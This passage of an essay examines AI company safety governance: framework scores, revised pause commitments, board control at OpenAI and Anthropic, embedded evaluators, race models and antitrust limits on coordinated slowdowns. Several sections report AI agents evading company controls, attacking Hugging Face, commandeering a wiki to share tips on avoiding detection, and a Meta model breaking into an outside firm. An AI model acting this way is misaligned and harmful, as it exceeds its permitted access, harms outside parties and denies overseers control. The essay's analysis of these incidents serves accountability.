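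A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last row of the table). Companies could therefore raise their scores a long way by copying one another, so an unrealistic standard can't be the only reason the scores are low. SaferAI has a stake in one of the results because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study discloses this.

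A framework's score is weak evidence of how a company behaves, because a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or work carefully under a thin one. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

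The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because Meta had written more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Scoring what companies do

The 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments on whether their publicly disclosed behaviour matched each of the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

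Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. The 11 disclosed nothing, but they may still have protected their weights, since a company has good reasons not to describe its security in public. An auditor with access to a company could distinguish secret precautions from missing ones, which this study could not do.

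The AI Safety Index combines documents, conduct and plans. Its publisher is the Future of Life Institute, the group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so it is hardly neutral about the industry, although it has independent experts do the grading. They mark companies in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
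- information sharing

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Alibaba the lowest, a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities.

OpenAI did well in all these comparisons, yet within a year its agents had spent weeks getting around its controls before anyone stopped them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even well-conducted studies might have missed this, because ignored warnings do not show up in a framework or a public disclosure. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a company will notice trouble and act on it. The failure does not prove that OpenAI was worse than its rivals, since Anthropic, Google and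 Meta had intrusions of their own.

### When companies change the rules

The two companies that came top of the SaferAI study have both since replaced the frameworks that earned them their scores.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It had previously promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not protect the ones it had. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

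That reasoning is serious, and many people outside the company share it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no single company could credibly slow down on its own. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when the race is close and stopping is expensive, and the company decided under those conditions that it could no longer keep its commitment. The clause about rivals in its earlier framework was already a sign that this might happen.

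OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack. It too had loosened its rules before. The April 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Those conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

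Revisions like these are hard for outsiders to assess. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer over time without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of each change and the reason for it. Readers could then tell whether a company changed a rule because it was mistaken or because it had become inconvenient.

### The statement against Anthropic

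On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The main charge was that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

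Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first. The ranking and the statement are consistent, because the best company in an industry can still be unsafe, and Anthropic's grade was only a C+. The statement also does not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's 34% is inadequate has to think the same of xAI's 16%. The case for singling out Anthropic is that it has built its reputation on safety, and customers, recruits and legislators may trust it for that reason.

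The charge that Anthropic is racing is harder to answer than the label. Amodei (2026) set out the company's position the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes laws to slow AI development. He concedes a "real tension" in staying ahead, which gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a new unilateral promise of a kind, but he attaches no threshold to it, so nobody outside the company could show that the condition for stopping had been met.

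### The defence of voluntary promises

Companies have a fair case for keeping some discretion. Nobody has decades of accident records for frontier AI, as engineers do for aircraft, and a threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A company that could never revise its rules would have to keep running useless tests or write rules so loose that they never needed revising. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the company decides whether a rule is out of date, and its profits depend on the answer.

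The promises have also had effects, including the temporary pauses in development at OpenAI and Anthropic and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. The research group Epoch AI later found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so the concern was more than marketing. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with added safeguards. These cases show that companies will accept delays of weeks or months, but they are much weaker evidence about what a company would do if safety required it to give up its market position.

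Amodei's broader defence is the "race to the top", in which a careful company improves its rivals by competing with them. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He thinks customers and journalists can exert similar pressure, and that rivals can adopt published safety techniques directly.

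Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Seoul commitments then spread the idea to companies that might not have thought of it themselves. But companies seem to have copied the form of these documents faster than their content. A company with the best governance provisions in the SaferAI study would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a senior executive with responsibility for risk, while the median score was zero. Banks have had chief risk officers for decades, and appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough, so immature science is a poor excuse for not doing it.

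Competition can also spread bad practice through the frameworks themselves. If several companies may relax their safeguards whenever a rival has weaker ones, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them without anyone breaking a promise. Amodei acknowledges that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but believes the race to the top is a powerful counterweight. He no longer relies on it alone, since his essay asks for laws that would make risk assessments, testing and audits compulsory for Anthropic and its rivals.

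## Finding who inside a company can stop a dangerous project

A company that can rewrite its own safety rules is only as careful as the people who decide when to rewrite them. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a test for finding out who those people are. They treat control as something a person has. That person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and must have something to lose by not acting. The test puts three questions to a company:

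1. Which person inside the company has the power to refuse, and who is held responsible if the project goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders examine the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start producing new AI more quickly than people can review it?

A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way of stopping a project that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can say so. The most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of last-minute stops is less informative because frequent ones may mean that earlier checks are weak. On the third question, each company would publish how long a new model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it.

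A named executive who has to explain a decision is answerable for it, but is accountable only if a bad explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they stand to benefit if companies adopt the idea. The questions are still useful, because outsiders can check the answers.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money if a pending share sale, which valued the company at $86 billion,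 fell through. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

A law firm's review for OpenAI later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained themselves badly and lost support they might otherwise have had. But the episode shows that a legal power gives directors little control when the staff can walk out and a rich partner is ready to hire them. Directors who tried to halt a project for safety reasons would face the same threat unless the staff agreed with them.

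### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, has checked the company's compliance with each one. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must ignore the shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

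The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has a named chair, Zico Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI therefore has a better answer to the first question than most of its rivals, although the public does not know when or why the committee used this power.

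Kolter was giving evidence in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, now owns a competitor and accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The suit did not undo the restructuring, and the nonprofit still had its powers in September, but directors had to testify under oath. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description, because the nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions.

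The two boards also still have mostly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not also on the company's board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. If the nonprofit and the company disagreed, the other nine would be directors of both. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

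The break-in at Hugging Face tested this structure. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the agents to the hacking test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the outage in early July, the company resumed such tests on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. It is not publicly known whether anyone told Kolter's committee. OpenAI has also not explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee's right of approval covers tests of a model the company does not plan to release.

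In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the company's critical threshold for hacking. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. So people inside a company can stop training as well as a release.

### Who can remove whom

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | The company's board |
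| Anthropic | Trustees choose most of it | The board |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders; the founders have most of the votes | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg's side has most of the votes | The board, though Zuckerberg could then replace it |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders; Musk had most of the votes before the listing | The board, with the same difficulty |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Under Delaware law, that status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but requires little caution of them, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for neglecting the public purpose.

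The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would choose their own successors and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the supermajority rule still applies to all voting shares, shareholders could not reach the threshold without the co-founders, who hold a narrow majority of the votes. This protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it partly dependent on the founders, who include the chief executive it is meant to oversee. Neither the trustees nor the directors they chose have publicly overruled management about a model.

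Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, works under Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet's two founders can outvote all other shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg is the chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. One advantage is that he could cancel a dangerous project without risk of being fired for it. However, Meta has no counterpart to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, so if he wanted to continue, a worried director could argue or resign but could not win a vote against him.

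### What it costs to stop

Owners and lenders can influence a decision without a seat on the board. Even OpenAI's nonprofit has a financial stake in the company, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a long pause lowered the value of that stake, the nonprofit would have less to spend on its charitable work. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive the sale.

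Anthropic is less able to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of these run for years. Its SpaceX contract alone would cost $3.75 billion over three months, whether or not Anthropic trained anything. But the company could use those machines to serve customers of its existing models while a new one was delayed. Computing contracts therefore discourage a long halt to all development more than a short delay to one model.

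Since November, public investors have also been able to react to any delay by selling Anthropic's shares. They cannot outvote the founders, but a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who own shares. Employees' losses matter because staff can undo a board's decision, as the Altman affair showed.

### Staff as a check

Employees can also push towards caution. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Several colleagues who stayed, including Evan Hubinger, publicly supported his post. Anthropic announced its plan for outside evaluators three days after the resignation made headlines, although the timing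 does not prove that the resignation prompted the plan.

A resignation removes a worried person from the company's discussions, and it can alert the public only if that person is free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox, a news site, exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

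California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pre-training researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It covers reports to authorities and managers, but not posts on social media. Other employees in California are protected when they report a breach of the law, but this is little help if a reckless training run is legal.

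### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had promised to host independent evaluators permanently. The evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Embedded evaluators could learn of problems that a company would rather not disclose. After the Hugging Face disclosure, for example, researchers found that OpenAI had said nothing about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on evading detection.

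The promise went well beyond existing practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. Anthropic could edit a summary by METR (2026) of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, but METR approved the final text.

Agreeing new terms took longer than announcing them. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises their account and the companies' replies. Both companies feared that their secrets would reach rivals through evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose what they publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said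 that it removes secret details but does not approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of METR's six-person team. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that it can require the team to redact sensitive findings. Anthropic can therefore withhold the reasons for a conclusion.

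This happened within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), between 12 August and 29 October METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised them.

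Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That fear is reasonable, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research would work against the goal of safety. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

Access still revealed information the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

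### Warnings without a power to stop

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, and that it has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars.

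METR's published work answers some of this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator doing its friends a favour would be unlikely to publish either finding. But the findings do not settle the objection about removal, because METR's access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

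The November warning also came 113 days after the date it concerned, and by then Anthropic had released other models, including Mythos 5.1. This is the problem behind the third question in *Who Can Say No?*, and more access will not solve it if each review ends after the next model is released.

OpenAI began its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Both companies have announced that evaluators will assess and report, but neither has said that an evaluator can halt a training run or a release.

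Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, whom he has compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things that Anthropic's plan leaves out: pay that does not come from the bank, a known series of escalating warnings and orders, and the power to act at the final step. METR can claim a version of the independent pay, but no evaluator has the power to act.

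### The case for leaving the switch inside

People inside a company can act faster than any regulator. An executive can end a training run at once, while an official would first have to learn that the run existed. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack within two days of the alert that exposed them, whereas METR, with unusually good access, needed 11 weeks to assess one question at Anthropic. Insiders also know which warning signs are routine. If Anthropic was right that the flaws were minor, the government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows the danger of acting without that knowledge. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for most of this work, argues that the companies should get the engineering right themselves, with evaluators asking questions as auditors do.

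But the responders who decided on 27 June that OpenAI did not need to stop its test were also insiders. They had better access to the facts than any regulator could have had, and they made the wrong decision. Insiders' speed and knowledge help only if they choose to act, and they work for a company that loses money and time by stopping.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave the technical controls with the company but let an outside supervisor order their use. Supervisors could halt training runs above a stated amount of compute, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. A contract could create this power without a new law, but the company could break or leave the contract when a stop became expensive enough, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting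 oversight needs legislation.

Supervisors can fail as well. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An untested power to stop an AI project could fail in the same way. A company could test that power cheaply by having the named person halt a real training run while an evaluator watched, then publishing how long the halt took and whether anyone tried to overrule the order.

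## Getting rival companies to slow down together

Executives who can halt a training run may still see no point in doing so. If their rivals carry on, somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, and the company that stopped will have less money and less influence over how it turns out. Executives can therefore fear their own product and keep building it, especially if they think they are more careful than their competitors, which executives at every company can believe.

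### Two companies and four outcomes

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too but 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Scribner saw in the industry. Trust doesn't solve it, because a company certain that its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

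The 4 assumes that the winner gets to enjoy the prize. If racing might cause a catastrophe that also hits the winner, racing against a slower rival could be worth only 2. A company's best reply to a rival that slows is then to slow as well, since 3 beats 2, though its best reply to a rival that races is still to race. Both slowing and both racing are now stable. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when

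3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/2

So each company will slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Anthropic described itself as being in roughly this position in June 2026. It expected that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

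Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five things that make cooperation easier in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). One is trust, and the other four change the payoffs in the table. For example, Amodei said in September that companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing models could provide (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). If so, AI companies could keep increasing their earnings while developing new models more slowly, which would raise the payoff from slowing together. But the temptation to race is large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%.

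### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

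A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

up to the maximum of 1. If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses

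s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut enough corners to overtake. With μ and e both set to 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

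More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win through skill, and so has less to lose by taking risks with safety. The two best teams are also likely to be closer together. Knowledge of rivals raises the risk because a team that knows a rival is just behind it can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Without that knowledge, a team might gain nothing by cutting safety, since it could be far ahead or hopelessly behind.

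Later work has qualified both the result about knowledge and the conclusion that a race needs restraining. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that information also lets some teams see that they are too far ahead or behind for racing to be worthwhile. They found that knowledge adds to the danger mainly when a small lead is enough to win. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues found that regulation helps only under some combinations of risk and timing. When a race takes a long time and the risks are low, forcing everyone to be cautious can leave society worse off.

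All these models simplify a great deal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed a single winner, a single disaster and no possibility of a binding agreement. But harm can occur well before anyone wins, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The models are most useful for showing which facts matter, such as how close the leaders are and how much they mind losing.

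The result about knowledge also points to a problem for any joint slowdown. Companies would need to check on one another, which could reveal how close their rivals were. If the agreement then collapsed, they might race harder than before. An independent evaluator could reduce this danger by reporting whether a company had kept to the limit but not what it had built.

### What the employees asked for

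On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

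The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, that many of them "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. The signatories left open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it.

One version of the statement carried 1,171 names, and the AI blogger Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. When the total stood at 1,134, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 331 at OpenAI, 192 at Google and 63 at Meta, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news article. The organisers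 checked each person's employment. About 267 signatories withheld their names from the public list.

Almost half the early signatories therefore came from one company, and the statement cannot show what most staff at Google or Meta think. It is still stronger evidence of concern inside the industry than the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Most of the leading figures behind that letter were outsiders, and no company paused. Musk, one of those figures, went on to found xAI. This time, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' request, but they would not have had to give anything up until somebody built the tools.

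### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown to begin. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators enough time to confirm that they had done so. Training would continue. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believed that current models were capable enough for this research, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

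He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to make some of this coordination legally possible.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

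Three competitors replied approvingly the same day. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

Those details include who would impose a slowdown. Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers, and thought it would probably need industry funding. Musk doubted that officials understand the technology well enough to judge a model. He suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine one another's new models, because they have an incentive to find faults. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults to delay a rival's launch.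 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported deliberate pacing but did not want "a handful of entities" to control it.

None of the three replies included a speed limit, a date or a condition for stopping. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only one that outsiders could check. Musk had a commercial relationship to protect, since Anthropic rents computing power from his company.

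### The case for letting each company set its own pace

Mark Zuckerberg opposed the idea. On the day the employees published their statement, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reported. He saw wide access to AI as protection against control by a few companies and governments. On this view, an agreement among the leading companies would itself be dangerous, because the companies that set the pace of development would also decide whether anyone could overtake them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

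In September, Zuckerberg added that a joint slowdown was unnecessary because each company already has reason to train its models carefully. He argued that customers do not want agents that disobey them and that unsafe products expose a company to "significant liability". In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he gave the example of Meta delaying its Muse agent by several months over safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same. He also recommended using most computing power to serve people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement".

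Market pressure works best on faults that customers can see. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving a customer, and their victim was another company. A Meta model also broke into an outside company during a test. Liability could make a company pay for such damage, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. A limit that applied only above a high level of capability would leave smaller companies free to compete, but it would still help whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

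David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of asking for too much. He argued that since the two companies are the frontier, they can avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He told them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and to accept the discipline of product liability instead, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

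Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model quickly. The race model partly supports him, because a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. But the leaders are close together. Google took first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, at the end of October and had fallen behind both Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-November. His advice also raises a legal problem, because antitrust law may forbid rivals from agreeing not to build a product.

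### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds automatically. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, explains that agreements to limit output are usually among those few. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, since companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

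Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could reply that the people at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not their customers, and that a price war between engineers threatens nothing comparable. Felstead thinks a court might be sympathetic. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state lawsuits that a friendly federal government could not prevent.

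The legal danger depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause similar work until someone has dealt with the problem. Felstead compares three versions:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
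| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with one auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | The companies promise one another to pause | High |

Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they are also evidence that the companies have made an agreement. The version of a pause with the least legal risk therefore does the least to change the payoffs in the two-company table.

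Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety, with or without officials present. The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Companies can't get a European waiver either, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

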